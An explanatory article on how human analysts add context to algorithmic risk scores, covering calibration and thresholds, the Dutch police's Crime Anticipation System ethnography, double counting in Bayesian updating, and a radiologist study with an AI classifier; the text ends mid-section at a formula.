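# How Human Analysts Add Context to Algorithmic Risk Scores: Benefits, Distortions and Unchecked Information

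## What do analysts add to a risk score, and why?

A risk score is a number or category that a statistical model assigns to a person, place or event to show how likely a bad outcome is. Courts use such scores when deciding whom to release before trial, police forces use them to choose which streets or known offenders need attention, and child welfare agencies use them when considering whether to intervene in a family. In many of these organisations, an analyst looks into the case first and passes the score to the decision-maker with added material, such as a record from another database, a page from the internet or a sentence on why the risk is high. Contextual enrichment means adding such information or interpretation before the decision-maker acts.

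### From score to flag

A hypothetical benefits office pays 10,000 housing claims. It trains a model on its past reviews, and the model gives each current claim a score, which is the probability that a full review would find an overpayment. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example gives only three different scores.

| Score | Claims with that score | Claims with an overpayment |
| --- | --- | --- |
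| 1% | 7,500 | 75 |
| 5% | 2,100 | 105 |
| 30% | 400 | 120 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 300 |

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the whole population, which here is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. Scores are calibrated when they match the actual frequencies. Of the claims with a score of 30%, 30% contain an overpayment, and the scores in the other two rows match in the same way. Calibration is a property of groups of claims, because a single claim either contains an overpayment or doesn't, and nobody can tell from that whether its 30% was right.

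The office cannot review all 10,000 claims, so it flags those that score at or above a threshold. With the threshold at 20%, it flags 400 claims. A flagged claim is ten times as likely as the average claim to contain an overpayment, but 280 of the 400 are sound. The office also misses 180 of the 300 overpayments, because most claims sit in the lower rows. If it lowered the threshold to 5%, it would catch 225 overpayments, but it would have to review 2,500 claims, 2,275 of them sound. The choice of threshold depends on how many reviewers the office has and how much harm a needless review does, as well as on statistics.

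A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for criminal courts, also concerns base rates. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because its false positive rate (the share of people flagged among those who do not go on to reoffend) was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, an overview from the American research institute Brookings, gives the standard reply that different underlying offence rates can produce that gap without any bias in the model, and that people with the same COMPAS score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. The invented office shows how this can happen. Suppose a second district also has 10,000 claims, but 1,200 score 30%, 2,800 score 5% and 6,000 score 1%, and the scores are equally well calibrated. The same 20% threshold now flags 840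 sound claims, or 8.9% of the district's sound claims, compared with 2.9% in the first district.

A risk score can only be calibrated to a recorded outcome. Brookings gives the example of marijuana possession, for which Black Americans have had higher conviction rates even though estimated use is roughly equal across racial groups. A model that learned to predict those convictions would rate Black Americans as higher risk and could still pass a calibration test on convictions.

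Some risk scores are not probabilities. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) describes an English police force that has scored known offenders since 2016. A decision tree, trained on two years of data about prolific offenders, estimates the risk of reoffending from factors such as the time since the last offence and the number of offences. The system then multiplies this estimate by a harm score, which is the sum of fixed values for every offence in the person's career, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. The product ranks people, but nobody can check it against how often people reoffend, as they could with a probability of 30%. People with very different records can also get the same score. With made-up reoffending values, a person with one murder and a value of 0.4 scores 40, and so does a person with two burglaries and a value of 0.5.

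### From model to decision-maker

Police models come in two types, those that score places and those that score persons, and the analyst's job differs between them.

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the force no longer uses, mapped how likely a type of crime was in an area and made no predictions about individuals or population groups, as the Dutch justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* documents, through 31 months of fieldwork, how intelligence officers worked between the model and police management. In *Predictive policing*, Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (2017) evaluated the CAS pilot in four local teams. They treated enrichment as a separate step between the data and the map, before the map reaches the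 managers who direct patrols. They were more interested in the work process than in the model because, they argued, the value of even a very good prediction depends on what people do with it.

A model of persons produces a ranked list, or a number on a file. Here the roles tend to blur. In Marciniak's English force, an officer would filter the list down to their own area, open the case files behind a high score and often decide for themselves what to do next. The same officer is then analyst and decision-maker at once. In resource meetings the chain is longer, because senior officers with less direct contact with the field use the scores as a reference point. (Marciniak interviewed seven people in 2018, most of them police officers and all of them "power users" of the software, so his account is best read as a picture of how keen users worked with it.)

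Courts can use risk scores without an analyst. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, uses a defendant's age, history of misconduct and other factors to produce separate scores for any new conviction, a new violent conviction and failure to appear in court. A fixed decision framework translates these scores into recommended release conditions, which the judge may disregard. In child welfare, the people who see the score discuss it among themselves. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of such discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the distribution, in effect applying their own thresholds.

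### Three kinds of addition

Claim 4471, one of the benefits office's 400 flags, has a score of 30%. Suppose the model's only inputs are the time since the last review, the number of earlier corrections and the number of address changes in the past year.

The analyst might start with a database lookup, which retrieves a record that the organisation or a partner already holds. She checks the vehicle register and finds that the claimant bought a van two months ago. Marciniak's officers did something similar when they opened the case files behind a score, but their score was based on those files, whereas the benefits model had not used the vehicle register.

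Next she types the claimant's name into a search engine to look for open-internet information, which is anything on websites, forums and social media that she can find without special access. She finds a page where someone with that name offers a removals service, with a photograph of a van. The page is not an official record, and only the name links it to the claimant.

Then she writes a line for the benefits official: "Probably undeclared income from removals work." This is a stated cause, an analyst's account of why the risk is high. She inferred it from the register and the web page together, and neither contains it. A stated cause may differ from what drove the model's output, and here it must, because the model has no input for vans or web pages. Claim 4471 got its 30% because the claimant moved house twice. The stated cause may still be true, in which case the model flagged the right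 claim for an unrelated reason.

Readers can easily confuse a stated cause with a computed explanation of the model's output. A programmer can compute an explanation by changing one input and running the model again. If the score of claim 4471 drops from 30% to 5% when the address changes are set to zero, then the address changes account for the flag. This explains the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether moving house leads to overpayments, and it has no bearing on the removals business. Officers in Marciniak's force had some of this information, since they could see the components of each score and a spreadsheet set out the calculation of the reoffending risk. His interviewees nonetheless knew only in general terms how the system produced the scores. They read the case files and guessed what might have triggered a high number, and a colleague could easily mistake that guess for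 an explanation computed from the model.

Enrichment also differs from adjustment (or override), in which someone changes or replaces the score or recommendation. If the analyst crosses out 30% and writes 60%, or deletes the flag, she has adjusted it. If she leaves the 30% alone and adds the information about the van, she has enriched it, and the official has to decide how far the van should move the estimate. Enrichment can lead to adjustment. A chief inspector told Marciniak about a woman who turned up on the force's most-wanted list. Officers looked through her records and found that her score had risen because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry, though they had never charged her. The officers then adjusted the result by taking her off the list.

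### Why organisations want the additions

The simplest reason is that the model's data are old or incomplete. The reoffending part of the English score uses only the last two years of offending, and the force's records miss people whose offences took place outside its area. The score also has little information to use when someone has no history. A detective chief inspector described a woman who began to receive things through the post, then notices that she would be killed, then dead animals, until someone stabbed her. The case moved quickly and had no precursor in the data, so the system did not clearly show the risk. CAS had similar gaps. It used crime reports from citizens and businesses and, until the end of 2022, neighbourhood statistics, so it had no direct data on anything people had not reported. An analyst who phones a neighbourhood officer can fill some of these gaps.

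A risk score alone also doesn't show what action to take. Brookings points out that scores for defendants estimate the risk of misconduct if the court releases someone without support. They don't show whether a text message before the hearing would bring that person to court, which a judge who would rather not detain anyone needs to know. Case files sometimes contain the missing information. In one incident from the English force, officers had attended a dispute between two brothers and seen nothing out of the ordinary, but the case then received a very high score. A colleague looked into why and found from the history that the brother who had made a threat might pick up a knife and stab the other. The police then put much stricter safeguards in place.

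On the Dutch practitioners' site Website voor de politie, *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* similarly argues that data can never set patrol rounds but do give insight into a place's underlying problems. It gives the example of central Utrecht in the spring of 2018, where most serious crime was falling but thieves kept breaking into cars in the parking garages. Car crime in the garages calls for a different response than car crime recorded only by square, so someone has to add that detail.

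Analysts also add context because people want a human involved in the decision. Van Weel assured parliament that a CAS score was never enough for police to act, and that they always needed additional, current information and a human judgement. Legal duties of human review are another reason to involve a person. Brookings recommends that judges keep the power to overrule a tool, because unusual facts can always matter, and that they write a detailed explanation whenever they depart from its recommendation. It concedes that this discretion may make decisions somewhat less accurate and consistent.

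Analysts and officers also add context to protect themselves from blame. A chief inspector in Marciniak's study worried that a high score would be on the system, nobody would act, and someone would later ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" An officer who has opened the file and noted that the score reflects only old offences can answer that question. An organisation can therefore have good reasons to add context even if it doesn't make its decisions more accurate, so the fact that analysts routinely add it is weak evidence that it helps.

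### Two senses of "unvalidated"

Unvalidated information can mislead in two ways. First, it may be false. The removals page may belong to another man with the same name. Official records can also be wrong. An offender manager told Marciniak that a single tick box separated a suspect from a witness in the force's system, and an error there could change a score substantially.

The second is that the item may be true and predict nothing. Even if the van does belong to the claimant, it matters only if van buyers' claims contain overpayments more or less often than other claims with the same score. Suppose 50 of the 400 flagged claimants bought a van in the past year. If 15 of those 50 claims contain an overpayment, the rate is 30%, the same as the score already gave, and the official should ignore the van. If 25 of them do, the rate is 50% and the van is useful information.

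Checking whether an item is true is separate from checking whether it predicts anything. The analyst can confirm the van in a minute by rechecking the register entry. To find out whether vans predict anything, the office has to count across many past claims, which requires the register entry for all 400 flagged claims, including those where no analyst thought to look.

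## What happened when Dutch police analysts explained crime predictions?

The Dutch police's use of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) is the best-documented case of analysts adding context to a risk score, because a researcher sat beside the analysts for much of three years. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, *Organization Science*, 2022) describes the intelligence department of one police station in a large Dutch city from October 2016 to April 2019. The analysts were the department's 15 or so full-time staff, known as intelligence officers. The decision-makers were the local police managers, who scheduled patrols and specialised teams.

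Waardenburg, who did the fieldwork, observed the analysts for 565 hours and sat in on 47 management meetings, 123 briefings at the start of shifts and 14 gatherings of analysts from different stations. She also interviewed 33 people: 8 analysts, 7 data scientists, 13 managers and 5 patrol officers. The analysts let her do some of their work, so she searched databases, went through CAS predictions and showed new colleagues how to use the system. The names below are the study's pseudonyms.

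The station already used CAS when she arrived, so the account of the earliest period relies on documents and people's memories. The study also looks closely at only one station, although analysts from elsewhere said at gatherings near the end of the fieldwork that they, too, saw a need to replace the predictions. The researchers recorded what people did with the predictions but didn't test whether the predictions, or the analysts' changes to them, were right.

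### The model behind the map

The police hired three data scientists in 2012 to start work on predictive policing. They took the idea from PredPol, an American program, but built their own system, which kept sensitive data inside the police and let them choose the variables. They left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres, about the size of two football pitches. (The version of the study in Waardenburg's thesis gives the size as "125m2", which would be a square 11 metres across. The larger size appears in Mali and colleagues' evaluation of the pilot for the Dutch Police Academy and in the government's Algorithm Register, under *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*.) For each square, the data scientists took three years of history in two-week steps, which gave 76 rows of data. Each row held 47 predictive variables. Nineteen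 described the residents and their homes, such as the number of one-parent households and the average house price. The other 28 described past crime of the type being predicted, such as the days since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past two weeks. Each row also recorded whether that type of crime had happened during those two weeks.

A logistic regression estimated from these rows how strongly each variable goes together with the crime. Such a model has the form

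log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

where p is the probability that the crime will occur in the square, x₁ to x₄₇ are the variables, and b₀ to b₄₇ are weights that the regression derives from the data. Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds. The software then coloured the squares whose probability passed a threshold, with darker colours for higher probabilities. It ran the whole procedure again every week without anyone's help.

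Mali and colleagues report that in Amsterdam, where the police developed the system, the 3% of squares with the highest risk contained 13.5% of the burglaries on average, 4.5 times what randomly chosen squares would contain. Counting burglaries in neighbouring squares as hits raises the share to 30.6%, but it also enlarges the area, and the evaluators could not say by how much. They also could not establish whether these percentages held for the pilot teams elsewhere in the country.

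Random squares are an easy standard to beat, and comparing CAS with a plain map of recent burglaries would have been a more demanding test. Past crime largely determined the pilot's predictions, partly because the national database supplied only about a third of the variables that the Amsterdam version had used.

### Three steps on paper

The national pilot ran from mid-October 2015 to the start of February 2016. The ethnographers describe it as a test in five large cities, but the evaluation covers four teams, in Enschede, Groningen, The Hague and the smaller town of Hoorn. During the test, intelligence officers turned out to be the ones who could generate the predictions and pass them on to managers. Until then, they had mostly looked up information for colleagues who had no database access, which was low-status back-office work that required no knowledge of technology or policing.

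According to the ethnographers, the evaluators proposed a three-step work process. Actualising means adjusting a prediction to recent local changes. For example, if CAS marks a street for burglary but the police arrested the burglar who was active there on Friday, the analyst adjusts the prediction to account for the arrest. Interpreting means adding information about the crime, such as the method burglars in the area use most. Explaining means analysing in depth why the crime is likely to happen there.

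Dennis, the data scientist who led the development of CAS, wanted analysts to find out what attracts burglars to a street so that the police could remove the cause. He and his colleagues assumed that analysts could do this with access to police databases, without understanding the model. One of the data scientists said that the analysts "just get the maps".

Dennis also gave an example of such context. An analyst who knows of drug problems in the area might guess that drug users commit the burglaries. Drug users seldom prepare well, so the houses may be easy to enter, perhaps because the hinges and locks are bad. Each guess depends on the one before, and nothing in the prediction supports any of them. A manager who reads only the last guess could send someone to advise residents about their locks, even though nobody has inspected them.

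Mali and colleagues found that analysts in the pilot mostly attached old burglary records to the predictions, giving the addresses, times, methods, loot and offender descriptions from earlier cases in the same areas. The analysts considered informal conversations with neighbourhood officers at least as important as the databases, but included little of what they heard in the documents. The exception was the Hoorn team, which relied entirely on what neighbourhood officers knew. This took so long that the team could only do it for the forecast of six weeks ahead, and the forecast for the coming two weeks received no added information.

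The evaluators concluded that this enrichment mainly confirmed the predictions and did little to explain them. They thought "advice" was too strong a word for the result, since apart from lists of persons the documents supported only extra patrols. The analysts openly distrusted CAS, even though they found its predictions mostly unsurprising. Mali and colleagues doubted that the analysts' own estimates deserved more trust, because someone who plans patrols from old records does implicitly what CAS does explicitly. Agreement between the analysts and CAS was also weak confirmation, because CAS had already used the old burglaries to make its prediction. An analyst who finds those burglaries in the file and treats them as new evidence for the prediction is double counting.

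The police let each team decide how to enrich the predictions, but the teams ended up working in much the same way. The evaluators suspected that existing routines and culture were the reason, and also thought the police had perhaps expected too much of the analysts. The analysts had limited analytical tools and sometimes needed permission or help to go further, and their colleagues didn't necessarily appreciate it when they did more than usual.

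### Messengers

At the station Waardenburg studied, the analysts began by passing on every prediction, which the researchers call the messenger role. Managers wanted a weekly overview of the predictions. To make one, an analyst had to select every four-hour block of the week from a menu for each of four crime types, 168 selections in all. Whenever a coloured square appeared, the analyst typed the crime, day, time and neighbourhood into a Word document. At first this took a day or two to do well.

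The analysts gave no reasons for the predictions, because the map showed none and they assumed that managers knew what was behind them. They also passed on every prediction, because they feared dropping one that would come true. The managers found the lists too long and too vague. One of them, Rudy, said that managers were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad. Dennis said the analysts should add to the numbers by suggesting who might commit the crime and why.

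### Interpreters

To explain the predictions, as everyone asked them to, the analysts first tried to learn how the model worked. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show what each prediction was based on. "Even if it's only a top three," said Wendy, one of the analysts, that would already be something. The data scientists replied that it was hard to tell why the algorithm made a given prediction and that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning. They gave the analysts a list of the variables, but it didn't show how much each one had contributed to the prediction for a given square.

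This answer is hard to reconcile with the model the study describes. In a logistic regression, every variable adds its own term to the log-odds, so a programmer can compare a square with an average one and list the three terms that differ most, which is what Wendy wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average square has log-odds of −4, or a probability of 1.8%. In a marked square, a burglary four days ago adds 1.5, two more in the same fortnight add 0.8, many one-parent households add 0.2 and house prices subtract 0.1. The log-odds are then −1.6, or a probability of 17%, and the recent burglaries account for nearly all of the rise.

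Such a list would have told the analysts whether a prediction came from crime history or from population data, which one of them had wanted to know, although the regression can divide the weight rather arbitrarily between variables that usually rise together, as these two burglary variables do. The researchers call the boundary between analysts and model impassable, but they concede elsewhere that CAS was a relatively basic learning algorithm. On their own evidence, the organisation was at least as much of an obstacle as the mathematics, because the data scientists worked in another building, met the analysts about twice a year and saw no need for them to understand the model.

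Fred, another analyst, explained why he needed the reason. If a square was red because many crimes had happened there, he would suggest that patrols drive around. If it was red because population data pointed to wealthy residents, he would suggest warning them and getting them to improve their locks. Different causes do call for different measures, but he could not have learned the cause from a list of the top three variables. A high average house price can raise a prediction because rich homes attract burglars, or because expensive streets differ from others in some way the model doesn't measure, even if their locks are already excellent.

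Without the tool they had asked for, the analysts searched the police databases for possible reasons for the predictions and found what looked like faults in the model. They wondered why it predicted morning burglaries so often. Victims who had been out all day reported a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00, and the analysts inferred that CAS used only the start of it. With four-hour blocks, CAS would then record the burglary as happening between 08:00 and 12:00. If the burglary was equally likely at any moment in the ten hours, the probability that it happened in that block is only 40%, compared with 40% for 12:00 to 16:00 and 20% for 16:00 to 18:00.

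The analysts proposed a different calculation, and the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an analyst reported that CAS predicted car burglaries in areas closed to cars, Dennis replied that the location was in fact a parking area. The study doesn't establish who was right about this. If the analysts were right about the times, correcting the model would have improved burglary predictions at every station that used them, but the analysts could only correct their own documents.

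The analysts had more success learning what the police wanted. They printed predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what was going on in the area, what locks were on the doors, who lived there and how good the street lighting was. Managers told the analysts to be concrete and brief, and to dare to add suspects. The researchers call the resulting role the "interpreter".

### What they cut and what they added

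The full weekly list contained about 28 timeframes and 56 locations, an average of one timeframe and one or two locations a day for each of four crime types. The analysts reduced this to five timeframes and two locations. Some selection was necessary because managers couldn't have acted on everything.

The analysts deleted predictions that made no sense to them. For example, they removed burglary predictions when no burglaries had happened the week before. The model's variables already included the number of recent burglaries and the days since the last one, so it had marked these map squares despite the quiet week. An analyst who deletes a square for that reason uses the same fact twice. The rule also removes the predictions from which managers could have learned something new, since a list of last week's burglaries would already have drawn their attention to the other squares. The study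 does not indicate that anyone kept the deleted predictions and later checked how many had come true.

The analysts then added details to the predictions that remained. These included features of the area, such as a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and of its housing, such as "mainly student houses" or "outdated locks". They also included possible suspects who had been active in the area before. When CAS predicted the same crime for weeks on end, an analyst called Joey checked whether a single suspect kept turning up in the area, so that he could add a name, a picture and possibly the suspect's usual method.

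The analysts chose these details without knowing what had driven the prediction. Some may well have been correct and useful. If one person has committed most of the burglaries in a square, his name is more useful to a patrol than a four-hour block. The rehabilitation centre is weaker evidence, because it is there every week and so can't explain why this week's risk is higher. It might explain a risk that is high all year, but only if squares near such centres have more burglaries than similar squares elsewhere. The researchers don't mention anyone checking this. The analysts chose details that they could link to the prediction and that managers could use.

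*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* names only police records and police contacts as sources for these additions. The analysts used burglary reports, DNA matches, information from patrol officers and pictures that residents had sent to the police through neighbourhood WhatsApp groups. The study documents no searches of websites or social media, so it provides evidence about database lookups and stated causes, but not about how analysts handle material from the open internet.

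The suspects matter most for judging how the police described CAS to the public. As van Weel told parliament, the model's output never identified a person. But the managers at this station read a document in which an analyst might have added a suspect's name beside the predicted area, because the managers had asked for names. An audit of only the model's variables would have missed these names.

The managers liked the new documents. A manager called Harry said he expected the recommendations to add value because he assumed that people who knew CAS had thought about them. At the time, however, the analysts were giving up on understanding the system. Managers now set aside about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings for the analysts' advice. An officer called Jay noticed that he now had to report at the end of a shift whether he had been to the recommended place and what he had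 seen there.

### The 47% fall in burglaries

In the same period, the station won a national award, Harm Alarm, for the largest reduction in burglaries. It recorded 47% fewer burglaries than the year before. In internal messages, the managers gave most of the credit to the learning algorithm and the new ways of gathering and analysing data that it offered.

The award makes the figure less impressive. Some station has the largest fall every year, whatever methods it uses, and the winner will often be one that had an unusually bad year before. The figure also lacks a comparison with similar stations that did not use CAS. If burglary had fallen by 30% at those stations in the same year, this station could have expected 70 burglaries for every 100 the year before, and it had 53. That would leave a fall of 24% to explain, and a local cause such as the arrest of one prolific burglar could account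 for some of it. The researchers themselves mention that criminals may have been moving from laborious burglaries to cybercrime.

Even a fall in burglaries caused by better policing would not show that the algorithm worked, because managers received only a small selection of its predictions, chosen by analysts and accompanied by possible suspects. To find out whether the model, the selection or the suspects helped, the police would have had to give some districts the unedited map, others the enriched version and others the analysts' advice without CAS, and then compare burglaries.

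Mali and colleagues could not answer the question in their official evaluation either. They compared each pilot team's figures for September 2015 to February 2016 with the same six months a year earlier. The pilot plan had called for a comparison with other areas in the same year, but the evaluators rejected this because areas differ in population, buildings and wealth. Comparing each area with itself removes those differences, but not the effects of national changes from one year to the next. Comparing the year-on-year change in the pilot areas with the change elsewhere would have largely dealt with both problems. The pilot also coincided by design with a police campaign against crime in the dark winter months. The evaluators wrote that they could not rule out other influences, and they did not claim to prove an effect.

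Predictions can only prevent burglaries if officers are on duty at the right time. The team in the north of Groningen tried to move as many patrol shifts as possible to the late shift, when the risk of burglary was highest, and got its leadership's permission to deviate from the working-hours law. The planners refused to help break the law, staff invoked their own rules about rosters, and the structural change never happened. If an evaluation then found no fall in burglaries, it would provide little evidence about the quality of the predictions or the context.

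### Curators

At the station Waardenburg studied, the apparent success gave the analysts more standing, which they used to move away from CAS. They knew they consulted more sources than the model used. Their head of department, Rick, told them that human intelligence was by definition smarter than algorithmic systems, and Joey said he trusted CAS less than what he could find in the databases himself. The analysts asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool for storing and labelling police reports and looking for patterns in them. The tool had no learning algorithm, but it calculated crime times in a new way, as a weighted average over the whole period in which each crime could have happened.

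The researchers call this third role the curator. The tool could only show past patterns, not predict, but the analysts based their recommendations on it. They assumed that the patterns would continue, as anyone who plans patrols from old records must. They benefited from being able to see where every result came from. Louisa, for instance, spent a long time one Sunday reading and labelling reports of car burglaries, and saw a connection between them that she could point to in the text.

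Waardenburg's notes include an example of the times that CAS and the tool produced.

| Crime | Times from CAS | Times from the analysts' tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home burglary | Monday and Thursday 12:00–16:00; Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Tuesday 13:00–14:00; Thursday 11:00–12:00 and 17:00–18:00; Sunday 00:00–01:00 |
| Car theft | Every day except Monday 00:00–04:00 | Monday 08:00–11:00; Tuesday 14:00–15:00; Wednesday 00:00–02:00, 14:00–15:00, 17:00–18:00 and 20:00–22:00 |
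| Public nuisance | Saturday and Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Thursday and Friday 22:00–00:00 |

The two sets overlap for one hour of home burglary, two hours of car theft and none of public nuisance, although the tool's Friday evening block for nuisance runs into the first CAS block on Saturday. For car theft, CAS predicted the small hours on six days of the week, while the tool's times were mostly in the daytime and evening from Monday to Wednesday. The two sets can hardly both have been good guides to the same week. The analysts preferred their own times because they found them more explainable, but the study does not show that they checked afterwards which set had covered more crimes.

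For a while the analysts used CAS as a second opinion. Wendy said they would see a problem first, then look at CAS and note that it supported their judgement. By her account, a match let them point managers to the problem with more confidence, and a mismatch didn't weaken the recommendation because they already considered the problem evident. Eventually, she said, they stopped referring to CAS.

The managers didn't know which tools the analysts had chosen. Rick told his department not to tell them, since all they needed was a clear recommendation. The analysts had noticed that managers looked at their phones during explanations and then mostly followed the advice anyway. The analysts cut the long document down to a single slide that gave no source. One such slide advised testing drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights, because of disorderly conduct. Managers continued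 to say that CAS gave direction to police work, and the data scientists believed that the analysts were making its predictions meaningful.

This may not have made the police's predictions any less accurate. If CAS predicted burglaries for the wrong times, and if it mostly repeated what recent reports already showed, a careful reader of those reports could have done as well or better. But the managers could not have told if the analysts did worse. They thought they were following a statistical model that had come through a national pilot, but they were actually following the judgement of a small department whose hits and misses nobody seems to have counted. They also had little reason to ask how the analysts had chosen a place or a suspect, because they believed the model had done most of the choosing.

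### Other forces, and the end of CAS

The researchers warn that the station they studied was part of a hierarchical organisation where groups rarely met and managers valued brevity and action. In other organisations, people who use a prediction may want to see the evidence for it. In the English force that Marciniak studied, the officer who looked into a score often acted on it as well. Such an officer may explain the score wrongly but will know when they are ignoring it. The Dutch pattern would be more likely in that force's resource meetings, where senior officers were less directly involved in the cases.

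Officers can also ignore predictions without replacing them. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the American news site The Markup, examines Geolitica, formerly called PredPol. Reporters asked 38 police departments for data on where officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's worth. Its officers had reported visiting 129 of the 23,760 locations the software predicted, or about one in 184. Officers may have made visits they didn't report, and this is only one department. But if the figure is roughly right, the predictions could not have had much effect on Plainfield's crime rate, however good they were.

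The Dutch police began to phase CAS out on 1 December 2025, ten years after the pilot, and the Algorithm Register now lists it as out of use. Van Weel told parliament that the system had helped various teams but that its exact operational value had remained unclear. When the police tightened the quality checks on their algorithms, the criteria for CAS no longer met current standards, and the police judged that the shortcomings were not worth repairing. The last version had changed since the pilot. According to the register, it calculated its expectations from two 12-week counts, one of crimes of a given type in or around a square and one of known suspects of that type of crime living nearby. The register describes the data as anonymised, so the model used the number of suspects without the names that analysts had once added by hand.

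The human part of the process stayed the same on paper. Staff at a team's information hub combined the output with other police information and recommended how to deploy people and resources. Van Weel's assurance that the police never acted on a CAS score alone was true at Waardenburg's station, but probably not in the sense he intended, because by the end the analysts' recommendations no longer depended on the score at all.

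## When can added context improve a risk estimate?

Nothing told the Dutch analysts how far a nearby rehabilitation centre or a suspect's name should move a prediction. Probability theory has a rule for this. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If x stands for everything the model used and c for the item that the analyst adds, then

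odds(outcome | x, c) = odds(outcome | x) × P(c | outcome, x) / P(c | no outcome, x)

where the vertical bar means "given". The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the item turns up in cases that have the outcome with how often it turns up in cases that don't.

Suppose a benefit claim has a calibrated 10% risk of being overpaid, and analysts find some item, such as a web page advertising a business, for 30% of overpaid claims and 10% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so finding the item raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9 and the risk from 10% to 25%. Searches find nothing for 70% of overpaid claims and 90% of sound ones, a ratio of 0.78, so finding nothing lowers the risk to 8%. An analyst who raises the score after finding the item but leaves it at 10% after finding nothing will therefore overstate the risk on average. Among 1,000 such claims, analysts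 would find the item for 120, and the estimates would average 11.8% when the true rate is 10%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The x inside the fraction matters a great deal. If the model already had the item among its inputs, every claim with the same inputs has the item too, whether it is overpaid or sound. Both probabilities are then 1, the ratio is 1, and the risk stays at 10%. (This assumes that the model makes good use of its inputs. If it handles one badly, as the Dutch analysts suspected with burglary times, a person may be able to improve on it.)

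The same thing happens when a second item repeats the first. Say the analyst finds a copy of the web page she already has. Given the original, the copy is no more likely to exist if the claim is overpaid than if it is sound, so the risk stays at 25%. If she counts the copy as new evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, and reports 50%.

Double counting is harder to notice when a piece of information isn't one of the model's inputs but tends to accompany one. The benefits office's model in the earlier example used address changes. Suppose an analyst can also see whether a claimant has asked the post office to redirect their mail, which people do when they move. In these invented figures, redirection is more common among claims with high scores, but among claims with the same score, it is equally common in overpaid and sound ones.

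| Score | Claims with a redirection | Overpaid claims with one | Sound claims with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 3 of 75 | 297 of 7,425 |
| 5% | 20% | 21 of 105 | 399 of 1,995 |
| 30% | 60% | 72 of 120 | 168 of 280 |
| All claims | 9.6% | 96 of 300 | 864 of 9,700 |

Across the whole office, redirection is 3.6 times as common among overpaid claims as among other claims. An official who applied that ratio to a claim with a score of 30% would arrive at 61%, but the correct answer is still 30%. The official needs the ratio among claims with the same score, which years of experience with claims in general will not provide.

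### Wrong matches

Now suppose that in 20% of all searches the analyst mistakenly finds a page about another person with the same name, and that page always seems to show the item. The item then turns up for 44% of overpaid claims (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%) and for 28% of sound ones. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.6, down from 3, and when the item turns up, the risk of overpayment is about 15% instead of 25%.

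Only one search in five returns an item about the wrong person, but these make up about two-thirds of the hits because genuine hits are rare. If the analyst can check a date of birth, she can separate genuine hits, which indicate a risk of 25%, from false ones, which contain no information about the claimant and leave the risk at 10%. An empty search is as informative as it would be without these errors, because they add items but never hide them.

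### Better estimates and better decisions

Added context can improve a risk estimate without changing what anyone does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's information as what it adds to a person's decisions beyond what that person already knows. An AI that is useful to novices can have almost no marginal value to an expert, and making it more accurate won't help her if it improves only on things she can see for herself. The same definition can be applied to what an analyst adds to a model.

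The benefits office reviews claims with a risk of at least 20%. One item with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a claim's risk from 5% to 14%, which is still too low for a review. Two such items, if they really are independent, raise it to 32%, so together they lead to a review that neither would lead to alone.

The office will already review a claim that scores 30%, so an incriminating item cannot change that decision. An item that lowers the risk can change it, but only if its ratio is below about 0.58. If an office adds context only to flagged claims and looks only for grounds for suspicion, its analysts cannot improve the choice of whom to review. They may still help the reviewer decide what to look at first.

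### Radiologists with an AI and a patient history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals combine a model's output with other information. They had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospital from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's history added (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

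Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two groups show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed between conditions.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments scored 0.88. So the radiologists' assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

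Seeing the AI's predictions brought their probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they were close to zero and reduced it when they were in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient history improved accuracy slightly, reducing the average error of 22 percentage points by 4.0%, or about one point.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the odds rule in logarithmic form, with a weight on each source:

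log-odds stated with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log-odds stated without the AI

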